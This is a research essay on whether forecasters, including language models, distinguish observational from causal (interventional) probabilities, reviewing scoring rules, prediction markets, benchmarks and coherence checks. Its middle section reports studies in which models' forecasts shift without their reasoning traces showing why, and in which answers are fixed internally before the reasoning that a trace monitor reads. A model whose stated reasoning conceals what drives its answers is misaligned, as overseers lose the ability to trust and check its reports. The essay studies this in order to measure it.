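Suppose a donor gives ControlAI the full $1 million. At the end of 2028, anyone can score the 70% forecast but not the 39% one, because nobody will see what ControlAI would have done without the money. A rival forecaster that gave 70% and 68% would get the same score, even though its forecasts imply that the grant would have almost no effect. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) formally distinguishes a forecast's correctness for conditions that can occur from its correctness for counterfactual ones.

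Collecting more grants doesn't solve the problem if donors choose which projects to fund. In the example with strong and weak projects, 67% of funded projects succeed and 28% of unfunded ones do. A forecaster that gave those two numbers would look perfectly accurate in both groups. One that gave the correct interventional answers, 55% and 40%, would miss the observed rates by 12 percentage points in each group. That would worsen its Brier score, a standard measure based on the squared error of each forecast, by an average of 0.12², or about 0.014.

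Ordinary scoring therefore favours the observational answer whenever the donor knows something the forecaster doesn't. A developer who tuned a system to score well on such a record could make it less likely to give the answer donors need.

There is some direct evidence that a model's accuracy about outcomes can be a poor guide to its accuracy about effects. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three language models predict the answers of 59,508 people in 62 countries who took part in an experiment on climate messages. The models' errors on individual answers were only 7% larger than those of two simple regression methods, but their errors on treatment effects were about twice as large. Across countries, the two kinds of error were almost unrelated (correlation 0.10).

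Li and Ji also tried choosing a prompt by how well it predicted individual answers in the control group, the only test a researcher could use before running the experiment. The prompt chosen this way made the effect estimates worse in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. Another prompt, which this method would often not have selected, improved the estimates in eight of nine.

Part of the explanation is that the models missed individual answers by about 25 points on a 100-point scale, presumably because people differ in ways that no short profile captures. Being wrong about an average effect by a few points adds little to an error that large. A forecasting record has the same problem. Most of what makes it hard to predict whether ControlAI reaches 250 names has nothing to do with one donor's grant, so a system could be excellent at predicting the outcome and poor at judging the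 grant's effect on it.

Prediction markets have the same problem. In a conditional market, people bet on an outcome, and the organisers cancel the bets if the condition isn't met. The blogger Dynomight argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that prices in these markets reveal P(A|B), whereas a decision-maker needs P(A|do(B)). For example, traders might believe that Tesla would do slightly better without Elon Musk, but have heard a rumour that the chair of its board wants to ruin him. If she fired him, the rumour would look true, and she might go on to damage Tesla as well. The price conditional on his firing would then be low, even though traders believe that firing him would itself help Tesla.

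Dynomight also proves that adjusting the payouts can't fix this for markets that cancel bets when the final price is too low. The economist Robin Hanson, who in 1996 proposed using such markets to judge chief executives, replies in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that prices conditional on random decisions solve the problem.

The same remedy would work for grants. If a foundation settled its borderline applications by lottery, funded and unfunded projects would differ only by chance, and the causal forecast would score better. But with success rates of 33% and 47%, the averages in FutureSearch's study, the foundation would need about 180 projects in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

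### Should forecasters answer questions that nobody can score?

Some forecasters object to causal questions altogether. They argue that when an unlikely policy is adopted, its adoption is evidence about what else has happened. A forecaster who ignores that evidence and holds all else equal is describing a world that will never exist, so no outcome can show whether the description is right.

FutureSearch's instruction avoids part of this objection because it lets the rest of the world react to the decision. Only the start remains artificial, because the option is chosen without its usual causes. Randomised trials also assign treatments this way, so the question makes sense, but the objection about scoring still applies.

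The best reply is that decision makers have no substitute for causal forecasts. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 article by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and others, which argued that forecasts conditional on policies matter most to decision makers but can't be resolved in the real world. *Predictions as Public Works Project*, an essay about the forecasting site Metaculus, proposes asking for the causal impact directly, while accepting that no event will settle the answer. In the crisis example, a minister who accepted only forecasts that can be scored against ordinary records would reject a policy that reduces harm.

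### Independent tests

Forecasters' estimates of effects can be checked against trial results, where they exist. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the published plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised, and compared their forecasts with results released after the models' training data ended. On 862 effects from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra had a median error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for always predicting the average effect from the other papers.

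This is strong evidence that a current model can forecast interventional quantities in the real world. It doesn't show what causal wording contributes, because Vivalt gave the models a study plan describing the treatment and the comparison for every forecast. But the method would work well for testing FutureSearch's claim. FutureSearch's system could forecast the results of new trials with and without the decision framing, from descriptions that don't mention random assignment.

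Simulated worlds are another way to avoid the grading problem. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee and colleagues run a simulation to a chosen point, give the model a written report, and replay the rest of the simulation 1,000 times with different random numbers. They use the replays to estimate the true probabilities, and the researchers can also rerun the same world with an intervention.

The benchmark includes both observational and interventional questions. In a strategy game, models made a forecast, then revised it after learning one true fact about the future. When the fact should have shifted the forecast by more than five points, they revised in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time, but they misjudged the size of the change so badly that the fact didn't improve their forecasts on average. In a simulated epidemic, the prompt added one sentence saying that a share of the population would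 receive a vaccine on day 21. All 23 models in the comparison beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine.

The two kinds of question came from different simulators, so these results can't show whether a model distinguishes them. The epidemic simulation also has no confounding, because nothing in it prompts the vaccination. A better test would let simulated governments vaccinate when infections rise. The researchers could then ask what happens when a government chooses to vaccinate and what happens when the researchers impose vaccination, and replay the simulation to find the correct answer to each.

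Bai (2026), in *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions*, ran a similar test on four forecasting systems that aren't language models. These systems take a history of numbers and a planned future path for one variable, such as a price, and planners compare the forecasts under different paths. Bai asked the same what-if question after two histories. In one, a confounder drove both the planned variable and the outcome, and in the other the planned variable was independent of the confounder. A system that had worked out the planned variable's effect on the outcome would give the same answer after both histories.

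None of the four did when the confounder was hidden. The true effect was 1, and their estimates differed between the two histories by 0.57 to 0.95 on average. When Bai also supplied the confounder's past and future values, the estimates still differed by 0.40 to 0.78, although ordinary regression would have removed the difference. Further training on 3,000 simulated series with interventions cut the difference by up to 83%.

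These systems can't read an instruction, so the result doesn't carry over directly to language models. It does show that a system can forecast accurately and still answer questions about interventions poorly, even when the necessary information is in its input. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026) included language models and found that frontier ones were the best overall at forecasting how a simulated system responds to an event. Every model did much worse when the event fell outside its historical range, as a first-ever pause on AI training would.

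The nearest independent test of the wording itself is still Yanjie He's, which wasn't really a test of forecasting because the models had probably read about the prominent policy evaluations he chose. Even so, asking for mechanisms and confounders raised accuracy by 26.7 points on policies with obvious effects but only 13.8 points on policies with surprising effects. If that pattern holds for forecasts, asking for mechanisms will help least with the decisions where a donor's or minister's own intuition is most likely to be wrong.

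## Reasoning traces, model internals and coherence checks

A minister who imposes a policy never sees what would have happened without it, and most policies have no trial or simulator to estimate it. Without these, any evidence about whether a model computed the observational or the interventional quantity has to come from the model. Users can read its reasoning trace, researchers with access to its weights can examine its internal activity, and anyone can ask it related questions and compare the answers.

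### What a trace can reveal

A trace sometimes shows that a model used the wrong calculation. If a model is asked about an imposed policy in the crisis example and writes 0.64 × 0.5 + 0.36 × 0.02, it has used the share of crises among governments that chose the policy, so its answer is observational however it is worded. A model's inferences can also show which kind of question it is answering. Claude Opus 5 reasoned that a pause on AI training would pass only after a severe shock, which is sensible in a conditional forecast but an error in a decision forecast.

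A trace that sounds causal is weaker evidence. It might name crises as a confounder and discuss how the policy works, but end with a number that didn't come from that reasoning. Readers can rule this out only if the trace contains a full calculation that leads to the number. Many forecasts instead list considerations and then give a probability, and the same list could accompany 7% or 33%.

A better test is to edit the trace and see whether the answer changes to match. Sun and colleagues did this on Corr2Cause. When the premise was hidden, swapping the written graph usually switched the verdict. In the crisis example, a researcher could change the share of crises in the trace from 10% to 30%. If the model derives its forecast from the trace, the forecast should rise from 6.8% to 16.4%.

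Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested Eternis-Forecaster 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained for forecasting, on 354 questions that came with news articles. They removed one article at a time, which gave 1,303 comparisons. In 460 of these, the model's stated probability moved by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those 460 (23%), the reasoning trace changed no more than it normally does between runs of the same prompt.

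The 23% is a rough figure. The researchers measured changes in the trace by the overlap of words and characters, so a trace could count as unchanged even if one crucial number in it had changed. Each probability was an average of three runs, so some shifts may be due to chance. The model acknowledged fabricated evidence much more often. When the researchers inserted a misleading article, the model adopted its claim and cited the article on 81% of 489 questions. On 2.5%, it adopted the claim without mentioning the article.

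A causal instruction is also part of the prompt, so it too could affect the forecast without leaving a mark on the trace.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

Sarfati and colleagues also tested how much of a forecast is settled before the model reasons. They gave a larger model, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, an empty reasoning block to force an immediate answer, and compared these answers with the ones it gave after reasoning freely. The questions were open-ended, such as where a court hearing would take place. One set came from the same source as the training data, and two came from Al Jazeera's news coverage.

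| | Main test set | Al Jazeera, late 2025 | Al Jazeera, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer matched the most common reasoned answer | 67% | 64% | 56% |
| Rank correlation between forced and reasoned confidence | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

Reasoning raised accuracy on the main test set by only 1.9 percentage points. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning led to the correct answer 4% of the time and to the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

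A separate experiment on the 8B model used probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The probes predicted whether the model's answer would be correct, not what the answer would be. A probe applied at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, ranked a correct forecast above an incorrect one about 76% of the time. A probe applied late in the reasoning was no better at this ranking than the model's stated confidence, but its probabilities were better calibrated, with an average error of 4.4 points compared with 9.3 for the stated confidence.

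Probes also registered some influences that the traces left out. In the 107 cases where the forecast moved and the trace didn't, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast 78.5% of the time.

None of these experiments compared observational and interventional wording. An early answer doesn't mean that a causal instruction has failed, because the model reads the instruction before it answers and even a forced answer could reflect it. But the results do weaken the trace as evidence of how the instruction worked. It would be easy to run the forced-answer test with and without the instruction to see whether the forecast shifts before the model writes anything about causes.

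Models are probably less likely to settle on an answer early when a question needs calculation. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) could decode the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B from activations long before a monitor reading the trace could identify them, especially for easy questions that needed only recall. A model is unlikely to reach 6.8% in the crisis example without working through the steps, but it could much more easily produce a plausible figure for a real policy first and justify it afterwards.

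*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reports that an open-weight model sometimes kept its early answer even when its reasoning mentioned the premise that should have changed it. A model could likewise name a confounder and still report 33%.

A probe might reveal whether a model is working out P(Y|X) or P(Y|do(X)), but it would show only that the information is present in the activations. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) warns against assuming that a model uses the information researchers can read from its activations. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and check the effect on the output. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* reports such an experiment on ordinary answers, in which pushing activations along a probe's direction flipped more than half of the answers. The equivalent test here would be to find a direction that separates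 the two questions, push the model's activations along it, and check whether its answer changes from 33% to 6.8%.

### Averages that must match and averages that need not

Coherence checks need no access to a model's internals. They compare its answers with each other, using rules that any set of probabilities must obey. In the crisis example, governments adopt the policy in 12.5% of cases, so the two observational answers must average to the overall probability of harm:

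0.125 × 0.327 + 0.875 × 0.063 ≈ 0.096

The interventional answers don't have to. With the same weights, they give

0.125 × 0.068 + 0.875 × 0.105 ≈ 0.100

A model that gives 33% and 6% as observational answers but puts the overall probability of harm at 20% has made a mistake somewhere. The check is much less useful for interventional answers. A model whose interventional answers don't average to the overall probability may have accounted for confounding or may just be incoherent, while one whose answers do may have answered the observational question instead.

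Even correct interventional answers can pass this check. The averages, 9.6% and 10.0%, are very close, although the confounding is strong enough to make a protective policy look harmful. They differ only because the policy reduces harm by 10 points in a crisis and by 3 points otherwise. If it reduced harm by the same number of points in both situations, the averages would match exactly, however strongly crises influenced whether the policy was adopted. Rounding answers to the nearest percent could hide a difference this small.

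### Bounds on the interventional answer

The records also limit what the interventional answer can be. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give bounds that require no causal graph:

P(X and Y) ≤ P(Y|do(X)) ≤ P(X and Y) + P(not X)

In 4.1% of all cases, a government adopts the policy and suffers harm. Imposing the policy everywhere would not change those cases, so the risk of harm would be at least 4.1%. The records don't show how often harm would follow if the policy were imposed in the 87.5% of cases without it. It could be never or always, so the risk under an imposed policy is between 4.1% and 91.6%. By the same reasoning, the risk from withholding the policy everywhere is between 5.5% and 18.0%.

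These bounds would reject a forecast of 3% with the policy imposed, or 25% with it withheld. But they can never reject a model for giving the observational answer, because that answer always falls inside them:

P(Y|X) = P(X and Y) + P(Y|X) × P(not X)

The last term is always between zero and P(not X), so P(Y|X) always falls within the bounds. The check therefore can't detect when a model answers an interventional question with P(Y|X), which is the error a causal instruction is supposed to prevent.

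A causal assumption makes the bounds much more useful. Tian and Pearl tighten them for a cause that never prevents the outcome, and the same reasoning works in reverse for a policy that never causes harm. Imposing such a policy can't raise the risk above the current 9.6%, and withholding it can't lower the risk below that level. Both observational answers, 33% and 6%, now fail, while the correct 6.8% and 10.5% pass. But the minister would have to know already that the policy never causes harm, which is much of what the forecast was supposed to establish.

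### Published tests of coherence

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applied ten coherence checks to forecasters built on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Three of the checks involve conditional questions, including the averaging check above. In one example, the forecaster estimates the chance that the space industry's yearly revenue will exceed $1 trillion overall, given that the Democrats win the House of Representatives, and given that they don't.

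OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, failed the averaging check on 47% of the question sets from forecasting sites and 45% of those from news articles. A set counted as a failure if the answers were at least as inconsistent as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. The conditional questions begin with "Given" or "Conditional on", so they are observational. The study tests whether a forecaster's observational answers are consistent with each other, and includes no interventional questions to compare them with.

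Passing is weak evidence of good forecasting. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster could pass several checks, including the averaging one, by answering 50% to everything. By their betting-based measure, success on the averaging check had little relation to accuracy, with a correlation of 0.20 on one dataset and −0.11 on the other. The correlations were much higher, at 0.92 and 0.71, for a check that P(X) × P(Y|X) equals P(X and Y). Adjusting a forecaster's answers to satisfy one check didn't reliably improve its accuracy or its results on the other checks.

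In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had more success by training a second model to reconcile related forecasts from GPT-5.1. This reduced three kinds of inconsistency by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%. The second model also read GPT-5.1's reasoning traces, and without them the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. The traces evidently hold useful information that the probabilities lack, even if they don't show how GPT-5.1 arrived at each number. The study covers opposites, sets of exclusive outcomes, and events that imply one another, but not conditional questions.

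*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that most of the models it tested were highly consistent on simple checks involving mutually exclusive outcomes and chains of outcomes in which each one implies the next.

The coherence of a model's probabilities depends heavily on how the researcher asks for them. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models for 14 related probabilities about a stock's next daily return, each in a separate session. They calculated the profit a gambler could guarantee by betting against those probabilities. It ranged from 0.2% of the stake against GPT-OSS-120B to 20% against Mistral Small 3.2. The guaranteed profit almost vanished when GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions in one session, and rose significantly when the prompt mentioned that the user had drunk coffee that morning.

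If an unrelated remark about coffee can change a model's probabilities, researchers can conclude little from a shift after a causal instruction until they know how much an irrelevant change of wording would have moved the forecast.

### Comparing an answer with its parts

A more useful check is to elicit the interventional answer and, separately, the figures needed to calculate it. In the crisis example, these are the share of crises and the two harm rates under the policy. If a model gives 10%, 50% and 2% for these but 33% for the imposed policy, its answers are inconsistent, because the first three figures imply 6.8%. The 33% is recognisably the observational answer.

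In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) ran this check on seven recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. One problem describes batteries from two production lines. Technicians chose slow or fast charging for each battery, and the production line affected both that choice and whether the battery kept its capacity. The model gets the full table of counts and has to estimate how likely a random battery is to keep its capacity if someone charges it slowly, whichever line it came from.

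Each model answered ten such questions, and 68 of the 70 answers matched the model's own figures almost exactly. The two exceptions concerned the same set of 300 batteries:

| | Model's answer | Observational rate | Correct interventional answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, slow charging | 0.6735 | 0.6735 | 0.605 |
| GLM 5.3, fast charging | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.275 |

Both models gave the right figure for every part of the calculation, so they had the figures they needed but answered the wrong question. This is a very clear case of rung collapse, and Potash could have spotted the contradictions without knowing the correct answers.

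The other 68 answers are good evidence that current models can work out P(Y|do(X)) when the prompt makes the task explicit. But the prompt helps a great deal, because it names the production line as the only confounder and includes an instruction to disregard which line the battery came from. The check also can't detect a mistaken causal assumption that affects both answers. For example, a model that treats the policy as a cause of crises could give 33% for the imposed policy and supply parts that agree with it.

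Potash also tested the ordinary averaging rule on harder problems, in which the model had to infer a hidden fact, such as whether a news source was careful. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5, the mean gap between the direct answer and the average implied by the model's other answers was less than two percentage points. For every model, larger gaps went with larger errors. But the implied average was closer to the truth than the direct answer less than half the time, so a gap shows that at least one of the model's answers is wrong, but not whether the direct answer or the implied average is more accurate.

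### A paired test

The most informative test would ask a model both questions in separate sessions, for both the original crisis example and the version in which governments adopt the policy by lottery. The table shows the answers four kinds of model would give for the difference in harm, in percentage points, between cases with the policy and cases without it.

| | Governments choose: observational | Governments choose: interventional | Lottery: observational | Lottery: interventional |
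|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers both questions correctly | +27 | −3.7 | −3.7 | −3.7 |
| Ignores the causal instruction | +27 | +27 | −3.7 | −3.7 |
| Shrinks every association when it reads "causal" | +27 | +17 | −3.7 | −2.3 |
| Adds a warning and keeps the number | +27 | +27, with a warning | −3.7 | −3.7, with a warning |

The test also needs neutral rewordings, such as "How likely is it that" in place of "What is the probability that", and an irrelevant instruction about as long as the causal one. The causal instruction should change the answers in the confounded cases clearly more than these controls do.

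Separate studies have covered most parts of this test. Waldmann and Hagmayer asked people both observational and interventional questions, and Binz and Schulz adapted those experiments for GPT-3. Bai compared confounded and unconfounded histories, but used systems that can't read instructions. Potash used confounded tables and worded a few of the problems in three neutral ways, but didn't ask an observational question about the same treatment or include randomised cases.

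Lee and colleagues asked language models both observational and interventional questions, but in different simulators. Their results also show why the test should start with cases where the model can calculate the answer. In the strategy game, the models' average squared error was 0.119 after they learned a fact about the future. A forecaster who knew the true overall probabilities and ignored that fact would have had an error of 0.015. Errors as large as the models', which have little to do with the condition, could easily hide the difference between observing the condition and setting it.

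No one seems to have published results from the complete test on a current language model. Potash's battery problems would need only two additions to provide that test: a question about batteries that technicians happened to charge slowly, and a version of each table in which the technicians chose the charging method at random. Running all 1,590 of the study's prompts on GPT-6.1 Sol cost about $4, so cost is hardly an obstacle.
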